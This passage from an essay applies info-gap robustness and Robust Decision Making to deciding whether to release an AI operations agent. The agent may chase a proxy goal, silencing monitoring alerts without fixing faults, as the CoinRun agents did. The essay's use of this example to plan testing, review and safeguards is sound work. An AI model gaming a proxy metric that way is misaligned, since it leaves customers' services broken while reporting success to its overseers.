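For both kinds of release, the worst member of $U(h)$ is the largest, $f = 0.01 + h$. At that value full release is worth $9 - 100h$, so it meets the requirement up to $h = (9 - r)/100$. Reviewed release is worth $5.8 - 20h$, so it meets the requirement up to $h = (5.8 - r)/20$. At $r = 3$ these limits are 0.06 and 0.14, so full release is acceptable as long as no more than 7 tasks in 100 are distinguishing situations, and reviewed release as long as no more than 15 are.

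| Requirement $r$ | Robustness of full release | Robustness of reviewed release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5.5 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 5.8 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

Robustness falls as the requirement rises because enlarging $U(h)$ can never improve the worst case, so a higher requirement stops being met at a smaller $h$. To tolerate another 0.01 of error in $f$, a manager has to lower the requirement by 1 under full release but by only 0.2 under reviewed release.

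Robustness is zero when the requirement equals the predicted outcome. Full release has a predicted value of 9, so if the manager requires 9, any upward error in $f$ makes it fall short. Ben-Haim calls this property zeroing, and concludes that predictions are a poor basis for choosing between designs. However, the option with the best prediction can also be the most robust one at a lower requirement, as full release is at $r = 5.5$. Zeroing also does not apply to an option whose value never changes, although Ben-Haim and Cogan describe it as a property of all info-gap robustness functions. Not releasing the agent is worth 2 at every $f$, so it meets a requirement of 2 however large the error is.

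### Why a stricter requirement favours full release

The two robustness curves cross at $r = 5$, where both options tolerate an error of 0.04. Reviewed release is more robust when $r$ is below 5, and full release is more robust when it is above 5.

Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma, in which one option looks better on present knowledge but is more uncertain than the other. His example is a hole drilled in a metal plate under load. Stress concentrates at the edge of the hole, and the designer wants the concentration factor to be low. An unpolished hole is predicted to be a perfect circle with a factor of 2.0, but drilling may leave small blemishes that raise the stress a great deal. Polishing removes the blemishes but makes the hole slightly off-round, which raises the predicted factor to 2.9. The robustness curves for the two options cross at a factor of 3.3. A designer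 who needs a factor below 3.3 should leave the hole unpolished, and one who can accept a higher factor should polish it.

Full release corresponds to the unpolished hole because its predicted value is higher but falls faster as the estimate gets worse. If the company needs 5.5 per task, reviewed release barely provides that even if things go as expected, because review costs 4. A tiny rise in $f$ would push it below 5.5, so the company's best chance of getting that much is to release fully.

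This can mislead people in a release meeting, where raising the requirement sounds like caution. A board member who proposes 5.5 instead of 3 "to be on the safe side" switches the recommendation from reviewed release to full release, because $r$ is a floor on average net benefit and review lowers that benefit in ordinary conditions. Someone worried about harm should instead ask for a separate limit on losses.

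In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Info-Gap Theory*, Ben-Haim describes the resolution of an innovation dilemma as "never unambiguous", and he does not present the crossing point as a mechanical answer. When the requirement is near the crossing, the robustness figures are too close for the developer to choose on that basis alone, and some other consideration is needed.

One possible tie-breaker is opportuneness, which measures how easily an option could turn out better than expected. It is the smallest $h$ at which at least one member of $U(h)$ produces a chosen windfall, so lower is better. Suppose the windfall is 9.5 per task. Full release reaches that if $f$ is 0.005, which is only 0.005 below the estimate, while reviewed release can never exceed 6. Ben-Haim and Cogan suggest using opportuneness to break ties in robustness, since designers tend to care more about avoiding failure. At $r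 = 5$ it would favour full release. It deserves little weight here, though, because even if $f$ were zero, the value of full release would rise by only 1, while an unfavourable error could reduce it by many times that.

### When the shape of the shift is uncertain

So far, the uncertain quantity has been a single number. A developer may also be unsure how the whole mix of tasks will change, in which case $U(h)$ can contain distributions instead of numbers.

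Suppose the engineers sort past alerts into three kinds. Alerts about crashed programs make up 90%, and the agent can clear these only by fixing the fault. Another 8% are warnings about storage and memory, and the agent could silence one in twenty of those. The last 2% come from checks that customers wrote, and the agent could silence three in ten of those. The nominal estimate of the share of distinguishing situations is then $0.08 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.01$. Let $U(h)$ contain every mix produced by moving at most a share $h$ of all tasks from one kind to another.

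The developer does not need to guess the direction of the shift, because robustness is defined by the worst one. Here the worst shift replaces crashed programs with customers' own checks, which raises $f$ to $0.01 + 0.3h$. At $r = 3$, full release remains acceptable up to a shift of 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the workload changes in this way, and reviewed release remains acceptable up to about 0.47.

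These figures leave much more room for error than 0.06 and 0.14, but only because the list of kinds is short. If the developer adds a new kind of alert that the agent can always silence, moving a share $h$ of tasks to it raises $f$ by the full $h$, and the robustness falls back to 0.06 and 0.14. The simple analysis therefore already allowed for every new task being a distinguishing situation. A developer who reports 0.2 has to defend the claim that nothing worse than the customers' own checks will turn up.

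Ben-Haim and Cogan consider a mechanical part whose stiffness is described by a bell curve. The engineers trust the curve near its average, where they have data, but know little about extreme values. $U(h)$ contains every valid probability distribution that matches the curve near the average and differs from it elsewhere by at most a fraction $h$. Since stiffness is now random, the design must keep the probability of failure below a set limit. Robustness measures how wrong the tails of the curve can be before that probability exceeds the limit. A developer with many records of small outages and almost none of catastrophic ones could treat the size of losses in the same way.

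Machine learning researchers have arrived at something very similar. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system as the smallest change in its environment that pushes average cost past a chosen threshold $y$:

$$I_y(P) = \inf_Q \{\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \ge y \,\}.$$

$P$ is the distribution of test cases, $Q$ is a shifted distribution, and $R$ is the cost. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The method starts from a threshold because engineers find it easier to say how much loss they can tolerate than how large a shift to expect. The researchers compare this approach to the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which people found convincing because an unrecorded cause would have had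 to be unrealistically strong to explain the data. In their experiments, the designs with the highest stability kept performing well under a range of real and simulated shifts.

For the cloud agent at $r = 3$, the stability of full release is about 0.08 and that of reviewed release about 0.28, the same ranking as before. But the measure covers only shifts that change how common the tested costs are, because the divergence is infinite whenever $Q$ includes cases that never occur under $P$. This restriction is serious for an agent whose proxy goal never caused a loss in testing, although Namkoong and colleagues think it is usually mild because it is often natural to model costs as having a long, continuous range. If the test data contain no distinguishing situations, no permitted shift produces any loss from the proxy goal, and the agent's stability is infinite. The agents that Langosco and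 colleagues trained on CoinRun would have passed such a test perfectly on levels where the coin was always at the end.

The estimate can be poor even when the test data contain some failures. Namkoong and colleagues prove that estimating stability against a large loss of performance takes more data than estimating stability against a small one, because the former depends on rare, high-loss cases.

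### How the measure of distance changes the answer

When $f$ is the only uncertain quantity, any reasonable measure of error gives the same ranking. At $r = 3$, full release fails when $f$ passes 0.07, and reviewed release fails when $f$ passes 0.15. The estimate is 0.01, so 0.15 is further from it than 0.07 is, whether the developer measures error as a difference or as a ratio.

This stops being true when two quantities are uncertain. The estimate of $m$, the fraction of loss that review prevents, could also be wrong. It is easier to work with $1 - m$, the fraction that gets past review, which is nominally 0.2. To define $U(h)$, the developer now has to decide how much error in $f$ counts as equal to a given error in $1 - m$.

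One choice is to let both quantities be wrong by the same amount. The worst case for reviewed release is then $f = 0.01 + h$ and $1 - m = 0.2 + h$, and it meets the requirement of 3 as long as

$$6 - 100(0.01 + h)(0.2 + h) \ge 3.$$

The largest $h$ that satisfies this is about 0.093. The robustness of full release is still 0.06, since it does not use review.

Another choice is to let $f$ and $1 - m$ rise by the same proportion, to at most $0.01(1 + h)$ and $0.2(1 + h)$. In the worst case, full release is then worth $10 - (1 + h)$, which tolerates $h = 6$. Reviewed release is worth $6 - 0.2(1 + h)^2$ and tolerates only about $h = 2.9$.

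| What is uncertain at $r = 3$ | Full release | Reviewed release | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$, absolute error | 0.06 | 0.14 | Reviewed |
| $f$ and $1 - m$, equal absolute errors | 0.06 | 0.093 | Reviewed |
| $f$ and $1 - m$, equal proportional errors | 6 | 2.9 | Full |

The last two rows use the same estimates, formulas and requirement but lead to different recommendations, because the two error measures imply different drops in reviewers' effectiveness as $f$ rises. With equal absolute errors, review still prevents 74% of the loss when $f$ reaches 0.07. With equal proportional errors, review prevents only 23% of the loss when $f$ reaches 0.039, so reviewed release has already failed.

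Full release fails once $f$ passes 0.07. At that point, reviewed release is still acceptable if review prevents at least 57% of the loss. The choice therefore depends on whether reviewers would still be that effective if distinguishing situations were seven times as common as expected. An operations manager might have a view on this, but is unlikely to have one on whether errors in $f$ and $1 - m$ are comparable in absolute or proportional terms. The evidence may not settle the question, because the developer's own range for $m$, 0.5 to 0.9, includes values on both sides of 57%.

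Ben-Haim's examples have the same dependence. In the drilled-hole case, a matrix sets how much each irregularity in the hole's shape can vary relative to the others, and Ben-Haim treats that matrix as known. Someone who has drilled thousands of holes might well know it. Ben-Haim and Cogan also compare two designs for a flexible part that should move as far as possible under a fixed force. The predicted movement is 6 for the new design and 3 for the standard one, and their robustness curves cross at a required movement of 2.4. But the analysts had assumed that the new design's stiffness was three times as uncertain as the standard one's. If they had given both designs the smaller uncertainty, the new one would have been more robust at every requirement.

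*An info-gap framework for robustness assessment of epistemic uncertainty models* (Ajenjo, Ardillon and colleagues, 2022) examines how the choice of uncertainty model affects robustness results for the failure of engineering structures. In machine learning, *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of a smallest damaging shift to cover altered inputs as well as a changed mix of cases. Two weights set how much each kind of change adds to the measured distance, and if either weight is infinite, only the other kind of change counts. For the cloud agent, the mix changes when storage warnings become more common, and the inputs change when a software update rewords every warning. Choosing finite weights means judging which of these is the smaller step. The adjustable weights add flexibility, as Blanchet and colleagues note,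 but a developer could also use them to get a preferred result, so the measure of distance, like the requirement, should be fixed before anyone calculates the answer.

### Sniedovich's criticisms

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has been info-gap's most persistent critic. At the end of 2006 he started a campaign to stop its spread in Australia, and he calls it a "voodoo decision theory". His main arguments are mathematical and easy to check on the cloud agent.

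One argument against info-gap's novelty is that it is a case of maximin, the worst-case rule. Sniedovich (2007) proves this in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, although Ben-Haim's 2006 book called info-gap "radically different from all current theories" of decision under uncertainty. The proof uses a game in which the decision-maker picks an option and a horizon $h$ together, and nature then picks the worst value of $f$ in $U(h)$. The decision-maker's payoff is $h$ if the option meets the requirement at that $f$, and 0 if it doesn't. With the requirement $r = 3$, choosing full release with $h = 0.05$ gives a payoff of 0.05, since full release is still worth 4 at $f = 0.06$. Choosing it with $h = 0.07$ gives 0, because $f$ could be 0.08, where full release is worth only 2. The best guaranteed payoff comes from reviewed release with $h = 0.14$, which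 is also the info-gap answer. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) gives a related result, that under mild conditions info-gap selects the same option as a worst-case rule for sets of probabilities.

Sniedovich (2010) adds in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* that info-gap robustness is equivalent to the radius of stability, the distance from a system's normal setting to the nearest setting at which it breaks down. Sniedovich's *Review 2-2022* dates that concept to around 1962 and notes that engineers have used it properly for decades to study small disturbances around a setting they know.

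The more serious criticism is that the analysis is local. It covers only the neighbourhood of an estimate that, under severe uncertainty, may be little better than a guess. Sniedovich proves that the robustness figure stays the same however far the possible values extend beyond that neighbourhood. For the cloud agent, reviewed release has a robustness of 0.14 whether $f$ could reach 0.2 or 1, so the result would not change if the developer discovered that half of all tasks might be distinguishing situations.

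The sandbox study, worth $14f$, shows what this can hide. It meets the requirement of 3 at every $f$ above about 0.21. Across the range from 0 to 0.5 that the developer was prepared to consider, it is acceptable over more than half the values, compared with 30% for reviewed release and 14% for full release. Yet its robustness is zero, because at the nominal estimate it is worth only 0.14. Ben-Haim and Cogan assign zero robustness to any option that misses the requirement at the estimate, and Sniedovich notes that an info-gap analyst can discard such options at the start. (The percentages describe lengths of the range. They would be probabilities only if every value were equally likely.)

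The recommendation can also change with the estimate. Sniedovich gives the example of an investor who divides a budget between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% in the first asset. If both are 20, the most robust choice is an even split, and the robustness almost doubles. As the estimates vary, the recommended share of the first asset ranges from none to all. An investor who has no idea which estimates are right has no reason to trust one of these answers over another.

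In sum, Sniedovich argues that defenders of info-gap cannot claim both that the uncertainty is severe and that the estimate is good enough to support the answer. His *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* compares the method to feeding a rumour into a model and calling the output a robust decision.

### Ben-Haim's replies and what survives

On maximin, Ben-Haim replies that an analyst ordinarily needs to know the worst case to use it, whereas info-gap needs a requirement instead. The two methods can therefore lead to different choices. Suppose everyone agrees that $f$ could be as high as 0.06. The worst value is then 4 for full release and 4.8 for reviewed release, so a manager using maximin would choose review. A manager who needs 5.5 and uses info-gap would still choose full release, because it meets that requirement with an error of up to 0.035 in the estimate, compared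 with 0.015 for reviewed release.

This reply does not refute Sniedovich's proof that info-gap is a form of maximin. But info-gap applies maximin to the size of the tolerable error, while ordinary maximin applies it to the value of the outcome, so the two can still recommend different decisions. Info-gap is not the radically new method it was claimed to be, but that doesn't make it less useful to a developer.

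The point about worst cases is also weaker for a quantity like $f$, which cannot exceed 1 and so has a known worst case, in which full release is worth −90 and reviewed release −14. That worst case isn't useful, because maximin over the whole range from 0 to 1 would rule out ever releasing the agent, whatever the tests showed. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Ben-Haim warns that a worst case defined only by what is formally possible may make the analysis uselessly conservative. The developer usually lacks a meaningful limit below 1, and info-gap does avoid the need to name one.

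In the same article, Ben-Haim answers the charge of locality by arguing that starting from a model does not make a theory local. If the robustness is small, people should be confident in the decision only near the estimate, and if it is large, they can be confident over a wide area. The analyst has to judge whether a given robustness is large.

The reply seems right for an option that passes. A robustness of 0.14 means that reviewed release is acceptable at every $f$ from 0 to 0.15, however the developer arrived at 0.01. That robustness is nearly ten times the upper end of the sampling interval from the engineers' count of past alerts, so reviewed release is safe from ordinary sampling error, though not from a customer whose monitoring is so bad that $f$ is 0.5. But the reply doesn't help with the sandbox study, because one option's large robustness gives no information about options the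 analyst has already thrown out, or about which option is best outside the tested neighbourhood.

Ben-Haim's most ambitious defence is that the more robust option is often also the one more likely to meet the requirement. When that is true, the developer can choose the option more likely to succeed without knowing any probabilities. Ben-Haim illustrates this with a choice between a status quo whose outcome is certain and a promising but uncertain change. If the status quo meets the requirement, keeping it guarantees success, and if it doesn't, changing cannot lower the chance of success. He extends the argument to cases where both options are uncertain, but says it holds in many situations, not all.

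For the cloud agent, with only $f$ uncertain and $r = 3$, full release succeeds if $f$ is at most 0.07, and reviewed release succeeds if $f$ is at most 0.15. Reviewed release therefore succeeds whenever full release does, so it is at least as likely to succeed under any probabilities. A developer and a reviewer can agree on this even if they disagree completely about the odds.

When $m$ is uncertain too, that guarantee disappears. If $f$ is 0.05 and review prevents only 20% of the loss, full release is worth 5 and reviewed release 2. If $f$ is 0.1 and review prevents 80%, full release is worth 0 and reviewed release 4. Each option succeeds in some futures where the other fails, so the better choice depends on how likely those futures are. Changing the measure of distance also reversed the ranking in this case. With the sandbox study as an option, the guarantee fails even when only $f$ is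 uncertain, because the study succeeds only where both kinds of release fail. Someone who thought $f$ was probably above 0.21 would be right to choose the study, despite its zero robustness.

The ranking is most trustworthy when one option succeeds everywhere that another does, and the developer can then find the answer by comparing break-even points. Otherwise, the ranking depends on the estimate and the measure of distance. Ben-Haim also cites studies of foraging animals and financial markets in which robust strategies appear to be widespread, and reasons that competition would have eliminated those who bet badly. This is some evidence for robustness in repeated decisions, but much weaker evidence about a single release, because no population of developers has been making the same bet for long enough for competition to eliminate the bad bettors.

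A developer can reduce the problem of locality by repeating the analysis from other estimates, which Sniedovich calls advisable, if not imperative. At $r = 3$ and an estimate of 0.1, full release fails even if the estimate is correct, and reviewed release has a robustness of 0.05. At 0.25, the sandbox study is the only acceptable option, with a robustness of about 0.04. At 0.18, no option meets the requirement, so the developer would have to find another or ask the manager to accept less.

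## Robust Decision Making: finding the conditions in which deployment fails

An info-gap ranking can depend on the developer's starting estimate and on the measure of distance from it. Robust Decision Making (RDM), the method behind the XLRM table, needs neither. Analysts run each option through many futures, mark those in which it misses the requirement, and look for a short description of what those futures have in common. For the cloud agent, they might find that reviewed release usually fails when at least a tenth of tasks are distinguishing situations and each one causes a loss of 100 or more, a finding an engineer can act on.

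### Why it starts with a proposed decision

RDM grew out of an argument at RAND about military simulations. In 1982, after Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, a British task force began a two-month voyage to the South Atlantic. Everyone knew which forces would take part, so sceptics challenged supporters of RAND's combat models to predict the war with them. The supporters declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics reasonably wondered what insight they could get from an untrustworthy model. With RDM, analysts can run such a model under many different assumptions to learn which ones a plan depends on, without believing any single run.

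The method has five steps:

1. The people involved fill in an XLRM table like the one for the cloud agent.
2. Analysts run each option through many futures and store the results.
3. They search the results for simple conditions that separate the futures where an option fails from those where it succeeds. This is scenario discovery.
4. They compare the options inside and outside those conditions, so that people can see what they would give up by choosing one over another.
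5. They use what they have learned to design better options, and run those through the futures too.

Any step can send people back to an earlier one, including the first.

People usually agree on a forecast and then choose the option that does best under it. Under deep uncertainty, they may never agree on the forecast, and someone who dislikes a plan can attack the prediction behind it without discussing the plan. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that analysis built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions in these conditions. With Robust Decision Making, a developer and a reviewer who disagree about $f$ can both accept that reviewed release falls short when $f$ is 0.3 and $L$ is 100, because that follows from a formula they share. They can then discuss whether such a customer could exist and what to do about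 it.

### Counting the futures in which an option passes

Suppose the developer tests four values of $f$ (0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3), three of $L$ (50, 100 and 300) and two of $m$ (0.5 and 0.8). It chooses a loss of 300, which is above the range it had considered, because a stress test should include conditions people don't expect. Each of the 24 combinations is a future. The table gives the value of reviewed release, $6 - fL(1-m)$, in each.

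| $f$ | $L=50$, $m=0.8$ | $L=50$, $m=0.5$ | $L=100$, $m=0.8$ | $L=100$, $m=0.5$ | $L=300$, $m=0.8$ | $L=300$, $m=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.9 | 5.75 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| 0.3 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | −9 | −12 | −39 |

With the requirement $r$ at 3, and exactly 3 counting as a pass, reviewed release passes in 15 futures and fails in nine.

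RDM analysts often rank options by some form of the domain criterion, which prefers the option that performs acceptably in the most futures. If $V_a(j)$ is the value of option $a$ in future $j$, the score is

$$D(a) = \text{the number of futures } j \text{ in which } V_a(j) \ge r.$$

Full release passes in 12 futures, the sandbox study in six (those where $f$ is 0.3), and no release in none, because it is always worth 2. Reviewed release therefore wins. It also passes in every one of these futures where full release does. (Some critics say that counting futures amounts to assuming they are equally probable.)

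In 1962 Starr proposed a different version, which prefers the option that is *best* in the most futures. Here it would choose full release, which is the outright best in ten futures, often by several units, while reviewed release is in only two. But full release does very badly in many of the others, and a manager who mainly wants to avoid falling below 3 has little reason to care how often it is best.

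### Peeling away the futures that pass

Nine failures in a table of 24 are easy to inspect by eye. Bartholomew and Kwakkel put the usual number of futures at a few hundred to several million, often with a dozen or more uncertain factors. Analysts need an algorithm to find the failure conditions at that scale, and most use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It searches for a box, meaning a set of limits on some of the factors, that contains mostly failures.

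Two numbers describe a box:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{futures in the box}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all failures}}.$$

PRIM starts with a box containing every future, so coverage is 100% and density is the overall failure rate. It then tests removing a thin slice from either end of each factor's range, removes the slice that most improves the box, and repeats. It is called "patient" because each slice is small, typically around 5% of the remaining futures, so one poor cut does limited damage. With so few futures here, the thinnest slice contains all the futures that share one value of one factor.

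At the start, density is 9 out of 24, or 37.5%. Removing any one of three slices would raise it to 50%: the six futures with $f = 0.01$, the eight with $L = 50$, or the 12 with $m = 0.8$. But the last slice includes three failures. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) examines rules for choosing between slices of different sizes. One rule divides the gain in density by the number of futures removed, which favours the smallest slice here, $f = 0.01$. In the paper's illustration, with 110 simulated cases, the simplest rule would have removed a whole category of cases at once, including five of the 30 cases of interest.

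| Box | Futures | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 100% |
| $f \ge 0.05$ | 18 | 9 | 50% | 100% |
| $f \ge 0.1$ | 12 | 8 | 67% | 89% |
| $f \ge 0.1$ and $L \ge 100$ | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 78% |
| $f \ge 0.1$, $L \ge 100$ and $m = 0.5$ | 4 | 4 | 100% | 44% |

The second cut is also a tie, because removing either $f = 0.05$ or $L = 50$ leaves 12 futures with eight failures. The third cut removes the other. Ties like this are one reason different programs can give slightly different boxes. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a free software package, reports small numerical differences from a published analysis of the same data, though the overall conclusions don't change.

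After peeling, PRIM tries putting slices back, a step called pasting, to see whether an earlier cut went too far. Putting $L = 50$ back into the eight-future box would add four futures but only one failure, and density would fall to 67%. Restoring $f = 0.05$ would do the same, so PRIM pastes nothing. *REDS* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) found that pasting had a negligible effect in its experiments, and many studies skip it.

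The algorithm produces the whole sequence of boxes, and a person picks one by weighing density, coverage and simplicity. Analysts often measure simplicity by counting the factors a box restricts. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) cites advice to use no more than three or four boxes, each with limits on two or three factors. For the cloud agent, the box "$f$ at least 0.1 and $L$ at least 100" looks like the best choice. It holds eight futures, seven of them failures. Another cut would remove the one passing future but also three failures.

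The box misses two failures: one where $f$ is 0.05 and $L$ is 300, so distinguishing situations are fairly uncommon but each causes a very large loss, and one where $f$ is 0.3 and $L$ is 50, so they are common but each causes a smaller loss. In both, review prevents only half the loss and the value is −1.5. An analyst can run PRIM again on the 16 futures outside the box, but no second box describes these two well. The obvious candidate, $m = 0.5$, would contain eight futures and only two failures.

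### Revising the release

The failures suggest three things the developer could work on, one of which is better review. If $m$ were 0.8 in every future, the two failures outside the box and one inside it would pass, but the other six would still fail. In the worst case in the table, review would have to prevent nearly 97% of the loss, which is probably too much to expect from people.

The developer could instead try to keep deployments outside the box. Engineers could inspect each customer's monitoring before the agent starts work and turn away customers whose alerts are too easy to silence. Suppose this keeps $f$ to at most 0.05 and costs 1 per task. The developer could also limit the agent to systems with tested backups. Suppose that keeps $L$ to at most 100 and costs another 0.5.

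| Option | Futures passed, of 24 | Worst value | Value at the nominal estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 12 | −80 | 9 |
| Reviewed release | 15 | −39 | 5.8 |
| Reviewed, with inspections | 15 | −2.5 | 4.8 |
| Reviewed, with inspections and backups | 18 | 2 | 4.3 |

Inspections alone don't improve the result under the domain criterion, because they raise two futures to at least 3 but their cost pushes two others below it. Yet the worst value improves from −39 to −2.5, which most customers would care about a great deal. The criterion only reflects how many futures fail, not how bad the failures are, so a developer should report the worst value next to the count. Adding backups brings the number of futures that succeed to 18, and the six remaining failures are all worth exactly 2, the same as never releasing the agent.

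The safeguards lower the value at the nominal estimates from 5.8 to 4.3, a kind of loss researchers call the price of robustness. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, measured it on a standard test problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake. They compared three ways of searching for good policies by computer. The more a search took robustness into account, the more robust its policies were, and the worse they did in individual reference scenarios. Analysts run such searches partly because RDM requires a list of promising options from the start, and they can't use it to choose an option that nobody has proposed. If the developer had tested only full and reviewed release, the analysis would have described the failures without producing the backups.

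In the fourth step, analysts can compare options by calculating how probable the box must be for the safer option to do better on average. Reviewed release averages −8 across the eight futures in the box and about 3.9 across the rest. With inspections and backups, the averages are 2.75 and about 3.6. If the futures within each group count equally, the two options break even when the box has a probability of about 3%. People who cannot agree on a distribution for $f$, $L$ and $m$ may still agree on whether the box's probability is above or below 3%.

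### Carbon taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures

An early application to climate policy shows how the steps work when the model is too complicated to solve by hand. In 2000, Robalino and Lempert asked whether a government that taxes carbon emissions should also subsidise low-carbon technology. Economists disagreed, partly because subsidies matter most when markets fail in ways that standard models leave out. The study compared doing nothing, a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together.

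The model simulated many producers who chose between energy technologies with imperfect information, and who learned about new ones by trying them or asking others who had. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, including future technology costs, how fast news of a technology spreads, and how much damage climate change does. The researchers set a plausible range for each input and also required the model to reproduce economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. A search algorithm then looked for the most varied set of inputs that met these conditions and found 1,611 futures. All matched the same history, but their emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

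The researchers ran the four policies through every future and measured each one's regret in terms of world economic output. The tax alone and the combined policy consistently beat the other two. The tax alone did best when climate damage was low and new technology could spread with few obstacles, though the combination was only slightly worse in those futures. In the rest, the combination did best and the tax alone was often much worse. The researchers concluded that the combination was probably the more robust choice.

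The comparison had concentrated on a handful of the 30 inputs, so the researchers then used a search algorithm to vary the others and look for futures that contradicted their conclusion. The algorithm ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible ones.

The study came before scenario discovery algorithms. The researchers identified the inputs most strongly correlated with emissions, then compared the policies on charts of two inputs at a time. The study is therefore good evidence that the overall procedure can produce a clear answer without a forecast, but it is not evidence for PRIM. A developer could copy the fit to history by discarding any simulated future that contradicts the agent's record in earlier trials. This would help less with a distribution shift, since the 1,611 futures show how widely models that fit the same past can diverge.

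### What an agent developer would need

The table for reviewed release took a few minutes of arithmetic because the formula assumes the agent follows the proxy goal in every distinguishing situation. To find out what a real agent does, the developer would need a simulator or test generator that can create and vary such situations. For the cloud agent, this might be a set of copied servers and databases in which engineers can plant faults. They would vary how easily the agent could silence each alert, how much damage the unrepaired fault would do, and what the reviewers could see.

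The simulator would also have to check whether the service works, independently of the alerts. If it counted a cleared alert as a success, an agent pursuing the proxy goal of clearing alerts would get a perfect score. The simulator must also vary the feature that separates the two goals, which in CoinRun was the coin's position.

The amount of testing required depends heavily on how the tests are designed. Running 1,000 tasks in each of 1,611 futures would take over 1.6 million runs, and some agent tasks last for hours. A plan that needs fewer runs is to test the agent separately in ordinary and distinguishing situations, then calculate the average for any mix of the two. This works only if the mix itself doesn't affect behaviour, so it would give the wrong answer if the agent learned from earlier tasks or if reviewers became careless after a long run of harmless requests.

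No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use RDM to decide whether to deploy an AI agent, so the case for using it there rests on experience in fields such as climate, water and energy. Researchers have started to connect RDM with AI for other purposes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends it to governments that have to choose which emergency capabilities to build when they can't afford them all. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) uses AI to help people build the models that such planning requires. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and Kryś, 2026) reviews five research traditions as a basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI, and RDM is not one of them.

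Some technical work resembles the test generator, though. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for ordinary inputs on which a world model, a learned model of how an environment behaves, makes bad predictions. Its reporting rules would suit an agent developer well: researchers should report how many candidates they searched, retest each failure with fresh random seeds, and check whether it persists when the input changes slightly. If the cloud agent silences one disk alert, the developer needs to know whether it also does so when the disk is a little larger or the alert is worded differently.

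### How much the answer depends on the analyst's choices

The failure count for reviewed release could be very different even if the agent stayed the same. If the developer tested $f = 0.02$ instead of $f = 0.3$, failures would fall from nine to four. If the manager raised $r$ from 3 to 4, reviewed release would pass in 11 futures and full release would still pass in 12, so the domain criterion would now favour full release. A stricter requirement also favoured full release in the info-gap analysis.

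Defenders of RDM can reply that its main product is the description of the failures, which tends to be steadier than the count. With $f = 0.02$ in place of 0.3, the box "$f$ at least 0.1 and $L$ at least 100" still contains three of the four failures, with a density of 75%. This reply seems right but incomplete, because the edges of the box also depend on the values the developer happened to test. When $L$ is 100, reviewed release starts to fail just above $f = 0.06$ if $m$ is 0.5, and just above 0.15 if $m$ is 0.8. A manager who used 0.1 as a cutoff for accepting customers would be relying on an arbitrary choice of test values.

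Finer sampling helps, but PRIM is unreliable when simulations are scarce. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) explains why. PRIM judges each slice by the share of its sampled futures that fail. If the true share is $\mu$ and the slice contains $n$ sampled futures, the estimate's variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/n$. With 400 futures, a 5% slice contains 20, so if its true failure rate is 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. PRIM can easily cut the wrong slice, and a second set of simulations may produce quite a different box.

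There are several remedies:

- The rule-extraction method, REDS, first trains a flexible statistical model on the available simulations. That model then labels a much larger set of new futures as passes or failures, and PRIM runs on those. In the experiments by Arzamasov and Böhm, this reduced the number of simulations needed by 50–75% on average, depending on the measure of quality. The box can inherit the statistical model's mistakes, so the developer should check it with some real runs.
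- Resampling runs PRIM many times on random samples of the futures, each time with a random subset of the factors, and keeps the boxes that no other box beats on both density and coverage. It also helps with a weakness that Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, point out: PRIM always takes the best next step, so it can get stuck at a box that no single cut improves although a better one exists elsewhere. They found that the resampled version held up better on new data.
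- Adaptive sampling spends new simulations where they are most useful. Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, used it in a study of whether greenery reduces stress in Copenhagen, choosing new cases inside or on the borders of the boxes already found.

Adaptive sampling is especially useful when an agent's test runs take hours. The developer could first run a few widely spaced cases, then concentrate on customers near the point where release starts to fail.

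### Failures that don't fit in a box

A box sets a separate limit on each factor, but factors often trade off against each other, as in the two failures the box missed. Reviewed release fails when $fL(1-m)$ exceeds 3, so it can fail even at a low $L$ if $f$ is high enough, and the boundary between success and failure is a curve.

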